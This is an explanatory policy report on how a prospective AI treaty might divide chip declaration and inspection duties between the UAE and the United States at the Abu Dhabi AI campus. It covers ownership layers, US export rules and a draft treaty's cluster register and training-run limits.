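# Declaration and inspection duties for the US-run and Emirati-run parts of the Abu Dhabi AI campus under an AI treaty

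## What is being built in Abu Dhabi, and who holds each part of it?

The UAE–US AI Campus is a very large group of data centers under construction in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). G42, an Emirati AI company, is building it, and American companies are to run computers inside. If governments conclude a treaty to limit or monitor advanced AI, both countries will have some claim to responsibility for those computers, the UAE as the host state, where they are located, and the United States as the home state of the companies that run them. The treaty's drafters would have to decide which country reports the chips and which lets inspectors in. That depends a good deal on who owns, runs and uses each part of the site, and less has been published about this than the usual short descriptions of the project suggest.

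A declaration is a formal report in which a state tells a treaty body or its treaty partners what it holds or hosts. Arms control declarations typically list numbers, types and locations, such as how many missiles of a given type are at a given base. An AI declaration would most likely count the specialized chips that train and run large models, or their total computing capacity. Inspectors can show that a specific number is false, for example by finding 130,000 chips at an address where the state declared 100,000. At a site with an Emirati builder and American operators, the count could also be wrong by honest mistake. Both governments might omit a batch of chips, each assuming the other had declared it, or both might count the same batch.

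Under an AI treaty, inspectors would have the right to enter a site and compare what they find with what the state declared. The simplest inspection is a count. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said in May 2025 that one need only "send someone to a datacenter and count the server racks". *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025) quotes the remark with approval. Sacks had American export policy in mind, and a rack count shows only whether the machines are still there, not who owns them or whose work they are doing. No AI treaty of this kind is in force, and no state has a treaty duty to declare AI chips or admit foreign inspectors to a data center, so for now any division of those duties between the UAE and the United States is only a proposal.

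### The plan and the first 200 megawatts

President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, attended the unveiling of the campus on May 15, 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus will have 5 gigawatts of data center capacity on 10 square miles of land, run on nuclear, solar and gas power, and serve customers up to 2,000 miles away, an area with nearly half the world's population. The industry measures data centers by electric power because power limits how many chips a building can run more than floor space does. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. According to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), the full campus could draw power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand.

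A week after the unveiling, G42 and five partners announced the site's first big cluster, called Stargate UAE. Stargate is the joint venture through which OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank build AI data centers. The partners' joint release, SoftBank Group's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025), describes a 1-gigawatt cluster whose first 200 megawatts would go live in 2026. Three figures are easy to confuse: 5 gigawatts for the campus, 1 gigawatt for Stargate UAE within it, and 200 megawatts for the part of Stargate UAE that now exists.

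That part was built quickly, though a little later than its backers hoped. By October 2025 G42 had bought all the equipment that takes a long time to deliver, according to TechNode Global's *G42 Provides Update on Construction of Stargate UAE AI Infrastructure Cluster*. In December 2025 Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who heads the Abu Dhabi sovereign fund Mubadala, said the 200 megawatts would be ready in the third quarter of 2026. More than 5,000 workers were on site at the time, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). Completion was announced in December 2026. Khazna Data Centers, the G42 subsidiary that builds and runs the group's data centers, has finished two buildings, is starting to commission them (testing the power, cooling and other systems before regular service), and is mobilizing for the next phase, according to Telecompaper's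 *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) also reports two buildings and 200 megawatts. About 4 percent of the planned campus has therefore been built, and it is still being tested.

The research group Epoch AI tracks data centers using satellite images and company disclosures. It measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Its *OpenAI Stargate UAE* estimates 253,000 H100-equivalents for the first two buildings and about 2 million for the full gigawatt, with January 2028 as the median date for the full gigawatt. The latest high-resolution image used for these estimates, from November 2025, shows no clear sign of a third building, so the 2028 date depends on assumptions about construction speed.

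The UAE Embassy in Washington's page *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* gives 500 megawatts as the first capacity to come online in 2026. A year earlier, the ambassador gave 200 megawatts in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025), and Khazna reports having built 200. The embassy offers no breakdown. It may have added Khazna projects elsewhere, since 200 megawatts at the campus, another 200 that Khazna is delivering for Microsoft and 100 in the emirate of Ajman add up to 500, but that is a guess. Khazna's figure is the better one to use because Khazna is the builder. The published areas also differ, with 10 square miles (26 square kilometers) in the official release and 19.2 square kilometers in The National. These differences would matter in a declaration, because the 300-megawatt difference comes to about 380,000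 H100-equivalents at Epoch AI's ratio of chips to power, and inspectors cannot check a total until they know where the site ends.

### Five layers

"American-run" and "Emirati-run" are loose labels because different companies can hold different parts of the same building. This section separates five layers: the land and power supply, the building with its cooling, the chips, the operation of the computers, and their use. The breakdown below is for Stargate UAE, the only part of the campus with published partners and finished buildings.

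| Layer | Who holds it | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Land and power supply | Unknown | Neither U.S. Department of Commerce nor the companies named a landowner or power supplier at the launch |
| Building and cooling | Khazna, for G42 | Firm: company announcements |
| Chips | Probably G42 | Weak: an estimate by Epoch AI |
| Operation | OpenAI and Oracle | Firm: joint release by the partners |
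| Use | OpenAI and its customers, Emirati agencies among them | Fair: Epoch AI and statements by the partners |

Khazna is in effect the landlord. It provides space, power and cooling, and G42 is paying for the construction of the buildings, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*. Khazna is closely tied to the host state through Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who controls G42 and is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. G42 also has an operating arm, Core42, which runs chips for customers. Patel and colleagues place its machines inside Khazna's Emirati data centers and in the United States, with 10 megawatts in Fort Worth and a 70-megawatt campus in upstate New York. If a treaty gave the duty to declare to the operator's home state, the UAE would have to declare these American sites.

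Ownership of the chips is the least well-documented part of the project. The partners state in the joint release that Nvidia will supply its GB300 systems, but not who buys them. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* does not settle the question either. Epoch AI's entry lists the chips as "likely owned by G42" and cites reported export agreements under which "G42 and/or Oracle" can acquire 100,000 top Nvidia chips a year, which leaves open whether one or both companies would buy them. There is some evidence against G42 ownership, because the first export license under the 2025 deal covered chips for American companies with data centers in the UAE and none for G42, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*, which relays a Bloomberg report. But that was only the first license, and Washington has since loosened its rules for the UAE, in July 2026.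 G42 does own AI clusters somewhere in the country, according to Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs. He spoke of clusters "used and owned by G42" in a remark that the UAE Embassy reproduces, but he did not name Stargate UAE. The ambassador did not specify a buyer either when he announced in May 2026 that a first batch of advanced chips had arrived, at least as quoted in The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026).

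Company documents do not establish who owns the Stargate UAE machines, though G42 is a reasonable guess. A treaty that based the duty to declare on who owns the chips would therefore depend, at this site, on information the companies have not published.

It is much clearer who operates Stargate UAE, which is "built by G42 and operated by OpenAI and Oracle", according to the joint release. The partners did not specify how OpenAI and Oracle divide the work. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, spoke of pairing "Oracle's AI-optimized cloud" with national infrastructure, which suggests that Oracle runs the machines and OpenAI is mainly the customer. Epoch AI also lists OpenAI as the user. This uncertainty does not matter for dividing duties between states, because both companies are American.

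The American label fits the US-run part of the campus less well when one considers who will use it. Ellison also promised that the platform would let every Emirati government agency and commercial institution connect its data to the most advanced models, and OpenAI announced that the UAE would be the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide. In a hypothetical hall, G42 owns the chips, Oracle runs them, and an Emirati ministry is the main customer of the model running on them. The landlord, chip owner and main user would be Emirati, and the operator would be American. The published arrangements do not rule out such a hall, and whether its capacity counts as Emirati or American depends on whether one asks about the land, the chips, the operator or the users.

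The two governments already have some means of monitoring how the chips are used. G42 is piloting the Common Operating Picture, a system that tracks workloads cryptographically and is meant to give American partners a live view of American chips in the UAE. This description comes from the UAE Embassy, an interested party, and Helberg has stressed that the scheme is voluntary. The system serves American policymakers, so as it stands it would give nothing to a treaty body or to a third country worried about what both governments are doing in Abu Dhabi.

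### Is Microsoft on the campus?

Neither of the two Microsoft statements cited here mentions the campus, although many descriptions of it list the company among the tenants. In November 2025, Microsoft and G42 announced 200 megawatts of new capacity in the UAE, which Khazna will deliver and which should start coming online before the end of 2026. The announcement, carried by Zawya as *Microsoft and G42 accelerate UAE's digital future with major data centre expansion*, does not give a site. In an account of its UAE spending, Microsoft (2025) reports American export licenses for the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips (an older model than the H100) under the Biden administration and 60,400 more under Trump, for use in "our datacenters across the country".

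Microsoft's 200 megawatts are separate from Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts, according to Middle East AI News' *Microsoft and G42 announce 200MW UAE data centre expansion*, though both projects have the same landlord and target year. Khazna also has many other sites that could host Microsoft. S&P Global (2025) counted 25 Khazna facilities in operation, with sites in Masdar City, Khalifa City and several parts of Dubai, plus a 100-megawatt center then under construction in Ajman.

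Khazna describes its two finished buildings, which are planned for Stargate UAE, as the campus's *first* 200 megawatts. If Microsoft's capacity is separate and was to begin service by the end of 2026, at least the early part of it is probably somewhere else. Microsoft could still join in later phases. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reports that in October 2025 G42 was in advanced talks with Microsoft, Google and others about joining the campus. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI* quotes Talal Al Kaissi, a G42 executive, as saying the same month that the company was in "deep discussions" over the remaining 4 gigawatts with other American hyperscalers (the few companies, such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, that run cloud computing on the largest scale). Microsoft is therefore a likely future tenant. Its present Emirati capacity belongs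 in a national declaration, but there is not yet good reason to include it in one for this campus.

### The 80/20 split

The official release does not split the campus into American and Emirati shares, in megawatts or any other measure. The common summary, 80 percent American and 20 percent Emirati, is a simplification and would be a bad basis for a treaty rule. The release describes the computing capacity as "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". The second group could include a non-American operator such as Core42, if the governments approve one. But in the same release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised that American companies would operate the data centers, which taken literally excludes any non-American operator. None of these announcements assigns a hall on the campus to Core42.

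The 80/20 figure comes from press reports about chips. In May 2025 unnamed sources told Reuters, in a story carried by Malay Mail, that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. One fifth, or 100,000 a year, would go to G42 and the rest to American companies that might build data centers in the UAE. The arrangement would run at least through 2027 and possibly to 2030. Two days earlier, Bloomberg's *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025) had cited sources who gave the same division. Both stories warned that the deal was still under negotiation and could change. Within days, however, Patel and colleagues were describing a "guaranteed import quota".

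Even if the final deal kept those numbers, they would cover chips entering the whole country each year, and any of those chips could go to Khazna's other sites. The numbers also don't convert directly into shares of the campus. One fifth of 5 gigawatts is 1 gigawatt, the size of Stargate UAE, but American companies operate Stargate UAE. The reported quota seems too small for G42 to own all the chips there. Bloomberg's sources put G42's purchases over the life of the deal at the equivalent of 1 to 1.5 million H100s, while Epoch AI's estimate for the full Stargate UAE cluster is 2 million. The comparison is rough because the two figures may rest on different conversions, but it suggests that either the ownership is mixed or G42's allowance has grown since the draft.

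The Emirati share of the campus depends on whether it is counted by landlord or by operator. Stargate UAE is wholly Emirati by landlord, but the Emirati share of the entire campus by operator could be zero if Al Kaissi's discussions fill the other 4 gigawatts with American hyperscalers. The reported figure of 20 percent measures a different quantity.

The government-to-government framework, the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, might clear some of this up, but its full text does not appear to be public. A joint working group first met on March 26, 2026, and five American departments took part. The American side called its commitments "ironclad", according to Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement*. Yet Kamlager-Dove and Meeks (2026), two members of Congress, one of them the ranking member of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had to write to the Commerce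 Department to ask for the text of any agreements with the UAE on export controls, setting a deadline of September 2, 2026. Since senior legislators still had to ask for the documents the year after the unveiling, outsiders should be careful about stating what the agreements require.

### One campus or several?

The plan may be changing. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the UAE was quietly revising the project because of the war with Iran (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Iranian attacks in March had damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE and included a map. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the map correctly placed the site near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

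Six people spoke to Reuters anonymously, among them an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. Four expect the single campus to become a network of data centers across the country. Officials are considering putting some facilities underground, and two sources said that those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, might go inside mountains. Air defenses, blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling are also under discussion. The first phase would go ahead at its current site, with added protection. Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a final plan.

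G42 replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that the project's specifics were "subject to continuous review", which is not quite a denial. Khazna's December announcement fits either account, since the next phase it is mobilizing for could be more of Stargate UAE, which Reuters' sources also expect to continue. The first gigawatt will probably stand on one site near the air base, and the location of the other four appears to be undecided. Separate sites would probably share less power and cooling, which should make each operator's capacity easier to tell apart. But there would also be more sites to declare under a treaty, and a government that has just moved its military's data into a mountain is unlikely to welcome inspectors.

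## How do US export rules already divide the campus's companies?

The US Commerce Department already keeps a list of who may receive advanced AI chips in the UAE without a license. The list has been in force since July 10, 2026, and the full rule is in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. The department wrote the list for export control rather than for a treaty, but it names most of the companies likely to run halls on the campus, so a negotiator trying to divide the site would probably start there.

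The rule moved the UAE into a less restricted group of countries, which opened up many other exports, including some military goods. Commerce kept the license requirement for advanced AI chips sent to the UAE but exempted three classes of recipient.

| Class | Members | Also exempt for other sensitive goods? | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government | Government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces | Yes | None |
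| Emirati companies | G42 (including G42 Cloud Technology) and Core42 | No | April 6, 2027 |
| American companies | Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | None |

Commerce left state-owned corporations, government contractors and grantees out of the government class, so the state oil company would need a license for a cluster of its own, although the Emirati army can receive Nvidia's best chips without one. That exclusion is presumably why G42 has a separate entry, even though the UAE's national security adviser chairs it. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company, is not on the list. Commerce intends to look favorably on license applications involving MGX, but the law firm Morgan Lewis points out in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) that someone still has to apply.

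The American class covers every company that the press has named as a likely tenant. In September 2025, a person with direct knowledge of the talks named Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* (2025). All five are on the list, along with Oracle and OpenAI. Other companies can apply to join, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide. The rule does not cap the number of chips or include the reported 80/20 split.

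It also lists no sites. In the table for G42 and Core42, Commerce entered only the word "reserved" in the address column, and according to a note, an approved company may receive goods at any of its addresses in the UAE. By contrast, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let some foreign companies obtain a single authorization to build data centers "in specified locations", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Commerce never enforced that rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

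### A hall with three companies in it

Commerce waives the license only if "the ultimate consignee and all end users" have approval. Under US export rules, the ultimate consignee is the main party abroad that receives the goods, and an end user is a party abroad that receives and ultimately uses them. Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026), in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, advise exporters to check every end user, not just the purchaser. The purchaser may matter least, since Commerce states that a purchaser need not be on the list, at least for the wider exemption that covers other sensitive goods.

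In a hall with Khazna as landlord, Oracle as operator and OpenAI as user, Oracle would normally receive the machines, making it the ultimate consignee. The end user is Oracle, OpenAI or both. Both companies have approval, so the chips need no license in any of these cases.

Khazna does not appear on the list, and G42's entry probably does not cover it. Commerce expressly extended the eight American companies' approval to their subsidiaries, but did not do so for G42. It named G42 Cloud Technology inside G42's entry and gave Core42, another G42 subsidiary, its own entry. Neither step would make much sense if G42's approval covered the whole group. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* also counts only two approved commercial entities from the UAE.

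Khazna probably doesn't need approval, though, because as landlord it neither receives nor uses the chips. If it took delivery of servers to rent them out, it would be the ultimate consignee and its supplier would need a license. For now, the rule can operate without reference to Khazna, even though Khazna controls the building and its power supply and is the company inspectors would have to deal with first.

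If G42 owns the chips, as Epoch AI guesses, and leases them to Oracle, either company could be the ultimate consignee, depending on the contract. On November 19, 2025, Commerce authorized G42 to buy, in its own name, up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026). In January 2026 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the first deliveries would bring the initial 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE online, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. That is the best public evidence so far that G42 owns at least some of the chips there.

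G42 may not own all the chips in the first two buildings. One GB300 processor does roughly the work of 2.5 H100s, so Commerce's figure of 35,000 would equal about 88,000 H100s, a third of what Epoch AI estimates for those buildings. If Commerce was counting units with two processors each, the share would be about 70 percent. Either way, the rest must come from another batch or belong to another owner. Oracle is an obvious candidate, since Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* names it among the American companies that Washington had approved a month earlier.

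None of this affects the export rule at present, because both companies have approval, but it leaves a gap for a treaty. In the hypothetical hall where G42 owns the chips, Oracle runs them and an Emirati ministry is the main customer, every party has approval, each under a different class. Commerce needs to know only that no unapproved party is involved, so its list does not establish whether such a hall is American or Emirati.

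### Customers who never touch the chips

The test also leaves unclear whether a remote customer is an end user. A bank in Dubai that rents time on Oracle's machines uses the chips in the everyday sense but never receives them. If the bank were an end user, Oracle's suppliers would need a license for any hall with an ordinary commercial customer, which would defeat much of the purpose of exempting Oracle. It seems more likely that a remote customer is not an end user.

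Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) pointed out in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* that Washington had used conditions in export licenses to limit Chinese companies' remote access to Emirati data centers. Those limits ended when the licenses were no longer required.

Commerce closed part of this gap on November 19, 2026, with an interim rule set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule requires exporters to get a license for chips going to any overseas data center that supplies "significant" computing to companies that are headquartered in China or certain other countries, or whose ultimate parent is there. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure Commerce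 uses to rate chips. An H100 rates at about 15,800, so roughly 760 H100s would reach the threshold. That is 0.3 percent of Epoch AI's estimate for the first two Stargate UAE buildings.

Approval under the July rule doesn't override the separate restrictions on particular uses and users, which include the new one. The threshold applies both to single sites and to data centers linked into one system, and a later transfer that changes how the chips are used can make a license necessary. To stay below the threshold, an operator has to know who its customers are and who owns them. The November rule requires data centers to investigate customers for links to a short list of countries. A Dubai bank or an Emirati ministry could use any amount of computing power without coming near the threshold. A treaty that depended on use would require much the same information, but about all customers and in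 a form that inspectors could check.

### The deadline for G42

G42 and Core42's exemption lasts only until April 6, 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect. Commerce's explanation and its list do not quite match on what happens then. According to the explanation, the two companies will have to apply again if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by that date. The note attached to the list has no nationality condition, and under it the approval expires unless Commerce gives notice otherwise. On a strict reading of the note, G42 could become a U.S. company in March 2027 and still lose its exemption if Commerce did nothing.

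Morgan Lewis notes that the rule also does not define a "U.S. company". Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* takes it to mean a company with its headquarters in the United States. Leber and colleagues cite a reported Emirati promise that American investors would own most of G42. Even if that happened, G42 would not be a U.S. company under Morrison Foerster's reading while its head office remained in Abu Dhabi.

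In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). In September Bloomberg's unnamed sources described exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. They said G42 was also considering a new vehicle in the United States and had made no final decision on either option. G42 told Bloomberg that it does not comment on confidential discussions, according to TNW. Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in 2024, and the private equity firm Silver Lake already own part of G42, so a minority American stake is evidently not enough for Washington. A majority sale could also change G42's home state under a treaty, even though the chips would stay where they are.

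If April passes with no sale and no new approval, G42 keeps the chips it has, because the rule governs shipments and transfers and does not require companies to send chips back. New deliveries to G42 would need licenses again. Oracle's exemption has no end date, so the effect on Stargate UAE depends on whether G42 or Oracle takes delivery of the chips.

### Export records as a declaration

The licenses that preceded the July rule may have produced better records than the rule does. Commerce attached security and reporting requirements to the November 2025 approvals, according to Leber and colleagues. It does not appear to have published the terms, and the US government normally keeps export licenses confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether G42 had to report where its chips were or who was using them. Shipments under the July exemption need no license, so they carry no license conditions.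 Leber and colleagues conclude that the US government now has "less visibility" in the Gulf. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) mentions an Emirati commitment to prevent diversion and a renewed promise of matching investment in American AI infrastructure, but no new reports on chips.

Only ordinary export paperwork remains. Exporters report the type, quantity and value of their goods, and the consignee, in the Automated Export System, a US government database. They must also keep records for five years. American customs officials, the Census Bureau and Commerce can see the filings, and Commerce can demand the companies' records. US law otherwise keeps the filings confidential, and the UAE has no general right to see them.

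Even the US government's count may be incomplete, because the database covers goods leaving the United States and manufacturers assemble many AI servers in Taiwan. Servers shipped directly from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi would be subject to the same US licensing rules but would not appear in any US export filing.

The bigger difficulty is that export filings record deliveries, while a declaration has to state how many chips are on site now. In a hypothetical example, Oracle brings 60,000 chips to the campus in one year and 40,000 in the next, then scraps 5,000 and moves 10,000 to a hall it rents in Dubai. The filings add up to 100,000 chips and an inspector at the campus counts 85,000, although nobody has broken a rule. US regulations treat a move inside a country as a transfer only if the end user or the end use changes, so Oracle would not have needed permission for the Dubai move or had to report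 it as a transfer. An inspector with only the export filings could not tell whether the 15,000 missing chips had been scrapped, moved or stolen.

Present use is even harder to determine from these records, because a filing lists the consignee at the time of shipment, not the customers who arrive two years later. The closest thing the scheme has to an inspector is a Commerce export control officer in the UAE, who works with Emirati authorities against diversion. The monitoring system that G42 is piloting could provide some of this information for its own clusters, but the July rule doesn't require it. Commerce has been stricter elsewhere. Under the November 2026 rule, American companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil can receive chips without a license only if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. The July rule sets no such condition for American companies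 in the UAE.

All of these duties are owed to the US government. They give China, or any other state with reason to worry about a 5-gigawatt campus, no right to obtain figures or dispute them. Commerce also drew up the list without a public comment period and could change it the same way. A treaty partner that relied on the list would depend on a domestic decision that the US government had never promised to keep.

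## What would an AI treaty require to be declared?

A treaty would need its own list of what must be declared, with definitions that every member had accepted. The only binding treaty on AI so far, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention of 2024, contains no such list. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), it imposes no duty aimed at general-purpose models, and it doesn't require members to declare chips either. Anything more specific is a proposal by researchers. International proposals to govern AI through its computing power are still at the "conceptual or early negotiation stage", according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

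*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest draft text. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity. The draft's fifteen articles are meant to stop anyone from building an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead the treaty, and a new Coalition Technical Body would collect the declarations. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses and admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. Their draft is still the best one to test on the Abu Dhabi campus, because it is specific enough to show which provisions would fail there.

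### The register

The draft's basic unit is the covered chip cluster, a set of AI chips with more computing capacity, or more memory, than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each state must make sure that every such cluster within its jurisdiction is in a facility it has declared to the Technical Body.

That threshold is very low for a data center. Seven of the GB300 processors planned for Stargate UAE would exceed it, and a standard rack holds 72. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on Chinese customers starts at a level about 47 times higher.

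Each state submits a register of its clusters within 120 days of the treaty's start, and an updated one at least every 90 days after that. The register lists the location, type, quantity and interconnects (the links that join the chips) of all chips in the clusters, and their serial numbers "where available". In an appendix, Scher and colleagues give a timetable that conflicts with the 120-day deadline, with clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more registered on day 1 and the smallest ones only in year 2. Under that timetable, Stargate UAE would be registered on day 1.

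States must also give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, at home or abroad, and wait for the Technical Body to approve the move. Broken and retired chips count as working chips until the Technical Body has certified their destruction. These two rules would fill the gap in the export records. In the earlier example of Oracle's 15,000 missing chips, a notice and an approval would account for the 10,000 that went to Dubai, and a destruction certificate would account for the 5,000 that were scrapped.

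The required entries do not include a chip's owner, operator or user. An inspector would know where a chip was but not which company or government was responsible for it.

The serial numbers would at least help detect double counting, because if the UAE and the United States both registered the same hall, the same numbers would appear in both registers. Comparing the registers would not reveal a hall that neither country had registered. To find one, the Technical Body would have to rely on other records, such as chip makers' sales records, which Scher and colleagues recommend checking, or the tracking of new chips from the factory onward.

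### When two halls become one cluster

Under the draft, chips form a networked cluster if they are physically co-located, if the links between the machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if someone has networked them to perform workloads together. The bandwidth threshold is faster than internet connections outside data centers, so that ordinary people would not break the rules by accident. It is also meant to make it hard to train a model across many small groups of chips, each just under the limit.

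Suppose that Oracle runs 40,000 chips at one end of a Khazna building and Core42 runs 5,000 at the other, with no cable between the two halls and no customers in common. (This building is invented; no company has announced one like it.) The halls do not meet the bandwidth condition or the joint-work condition, but they share a building, which is enough by itself. One of the paper's examples of a covered cluster is "three eight-way H100 HGX servers residing in the same building". Each server has eight chips, half the threshold, so the servers count only when added together. The example mentions neither a cable nor a common owner. By the same reasoning, the Oracle and Core42 halls form a single cluster of 45,000 chips, partly American-run and partly Emirati-run.

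Scher and colleagues do not specify how close counts as "co-located". The term could mean in the same room, in the same building or inside the same fence, so Khazna's two finished buildings might count as one cluster or two. If it means inside the same fence, the whole 5-gigawatt campus would be one cluster, whoever the tenants were.

The other two conditions could also cause trouble. Network links in AI data centers often carry hundreds of gigabits per second, so two halls on a shared site network could easily exceed 25 gigabits per second even if they never exchanged any work. A training run can also span several data centers, as Google's Gemini training did (Scher and Thiergart, 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*). If Oracle linked its machines in Abu Dhabi to others in Texas for a single training run, neither country would host the whole cluster.

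Counting the halls as one cluster makes little difference to which chips a state must declare, since a single GB300 rack is already about eleven times the threshold. It would add only very small neighbors, such as a start-up with ten H100s in the same building. But it does affect who declares the cluster. If the UAE declares everything on its soil, merging the halls does no harm, because the total is 45,000 either way. If the United States declares Oracle's chips and the UAE declares Core42's, two states are responsible for one cluster, and each might report all 45,000 or leave the cluster to the other. Negotiators could avoid this by having states declare each hall separately, or by requiring that chips be networked as well as close together to count as one cluster.

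### How many chips are in 200 megawatts?

The register requires a chip count, but most public figures for the campus are in megawatts. Lennart Heim of the think tank RAND estimated in 2025 that 5 gigawatts could support 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, the generation just before the GB300. That is 2 kilowatts per chip, which must also cover cooling and networking. At the same rate, the first 200 megawatts would support 100,000 B200s.

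Scher and colleagues define an H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. A B200 performs about 2.3 times as many, so 100,000 B200s equal about 230,000 H100-equivalents, more than 14,000 times the threshold for a covered cluster.

Other methods give somewhat different totals. Epoch AI estimates that the first two buildings hold 253,000 H100-equivalents. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts a facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 megawatts, which would give 200,000 for the two buildings' 200 megawatts. That figure is based on the data sheet for Nvidia's H100 servers, which do less computing per watt than newer machines. The amount of computing per megawatt will also keep changing. Epoch AI's figures imply about 1,265 H100-equivalents per megawatt in the first two buildings and 2,000 in the full gigawatt.

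All three estimates are close enough to expose a grossly false declaration. If the UAE declared 50,000 B200s at a site drawing 200 megawatts, other governments would have good reason to ask what the rest of the power was for. But measuring power can't replace counting chips, because an error of 1 percent in the power figure is 2 megawatts, or about 1,000 B200s, which is more than 140 times the draft's threshold.

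### Training runs

States must also report any training run of more than 10²² operations to the Technical Body before it begins. Runs of more than 10²⁴ operations are banned. For further training of models that already exist when the treaty takes effect, the ban starts at 10²³. The report must include all the training code and data and an estimate of the number of operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing.

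These limits are tiny for a site as large as Stargate UAE. Under the paper's assumption of 8-bit calculations at half of the chips' top speed, 230,000 H100-equivalents working together would reach 10²² operations in about 44 seconds and 10²⁴ in about 73 minutes. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so nobody could legally train another model with that much computation. Under this treaty the campus would mainly run existing models, which requires no training report, and the chip register would be by far its most important declaration.

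Some smaller training runs would still have to be reported, and it is unclear who would file the report. The duty covers runs by a state "or any entity within its jurisdiction". If OpenAI trained a model in Abu Dhabi, the United States would have an obvious claim to jurisdiction because OpenAI is an American company, and the UAE would have one because the run took place on its territory. If the UAE filed the report, OpenAI would have to send its training code through an Emirati ministry, or at least let the ministry arrange access to it. OpenAI and the US government would probably not agree to that.

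### Lighter schemes

Scher and Thiergart had earlier described a simpler registry. The owners of AI chips or the operators of data centers would register the chips and their locations with a central regulator, and would update the entry after each sale. This registry records owners, which is an improvement for a site like Abu Dhabi. But Scher and Thiergart treat "AI chip owners / data center operators" as interchangeable, and at Stargate UAE the owner may be G42 while Oracle is the operator. The duty to register might also fall on Khazna, since they use "data center operator" for whoever is responsible for the building and leave the institutional details aside.

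They also suggest that a second registry could cover data centers that have no AI chips but could house them later, perhaps those that consume at least 1 megawatt. Khazna's two buildings could fall under it during commissioning, when they draw power for testing but may not yet have all their chips.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on what the chips do. Under its scheme, parties declare large-scale uses of AI chips, meaning thousands of chips over several months, and inspectors check whether the models, data and code match the declaration. Inspectors also check for undeclared uses in both known and hidden data centers. Stargate UAE would be well within this scope, while a hall with a few hundred chips would normally be outside it. Khazna could count the racks in its buildings but could not complete such a declaration, because only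 the operator or the user knows what is running.

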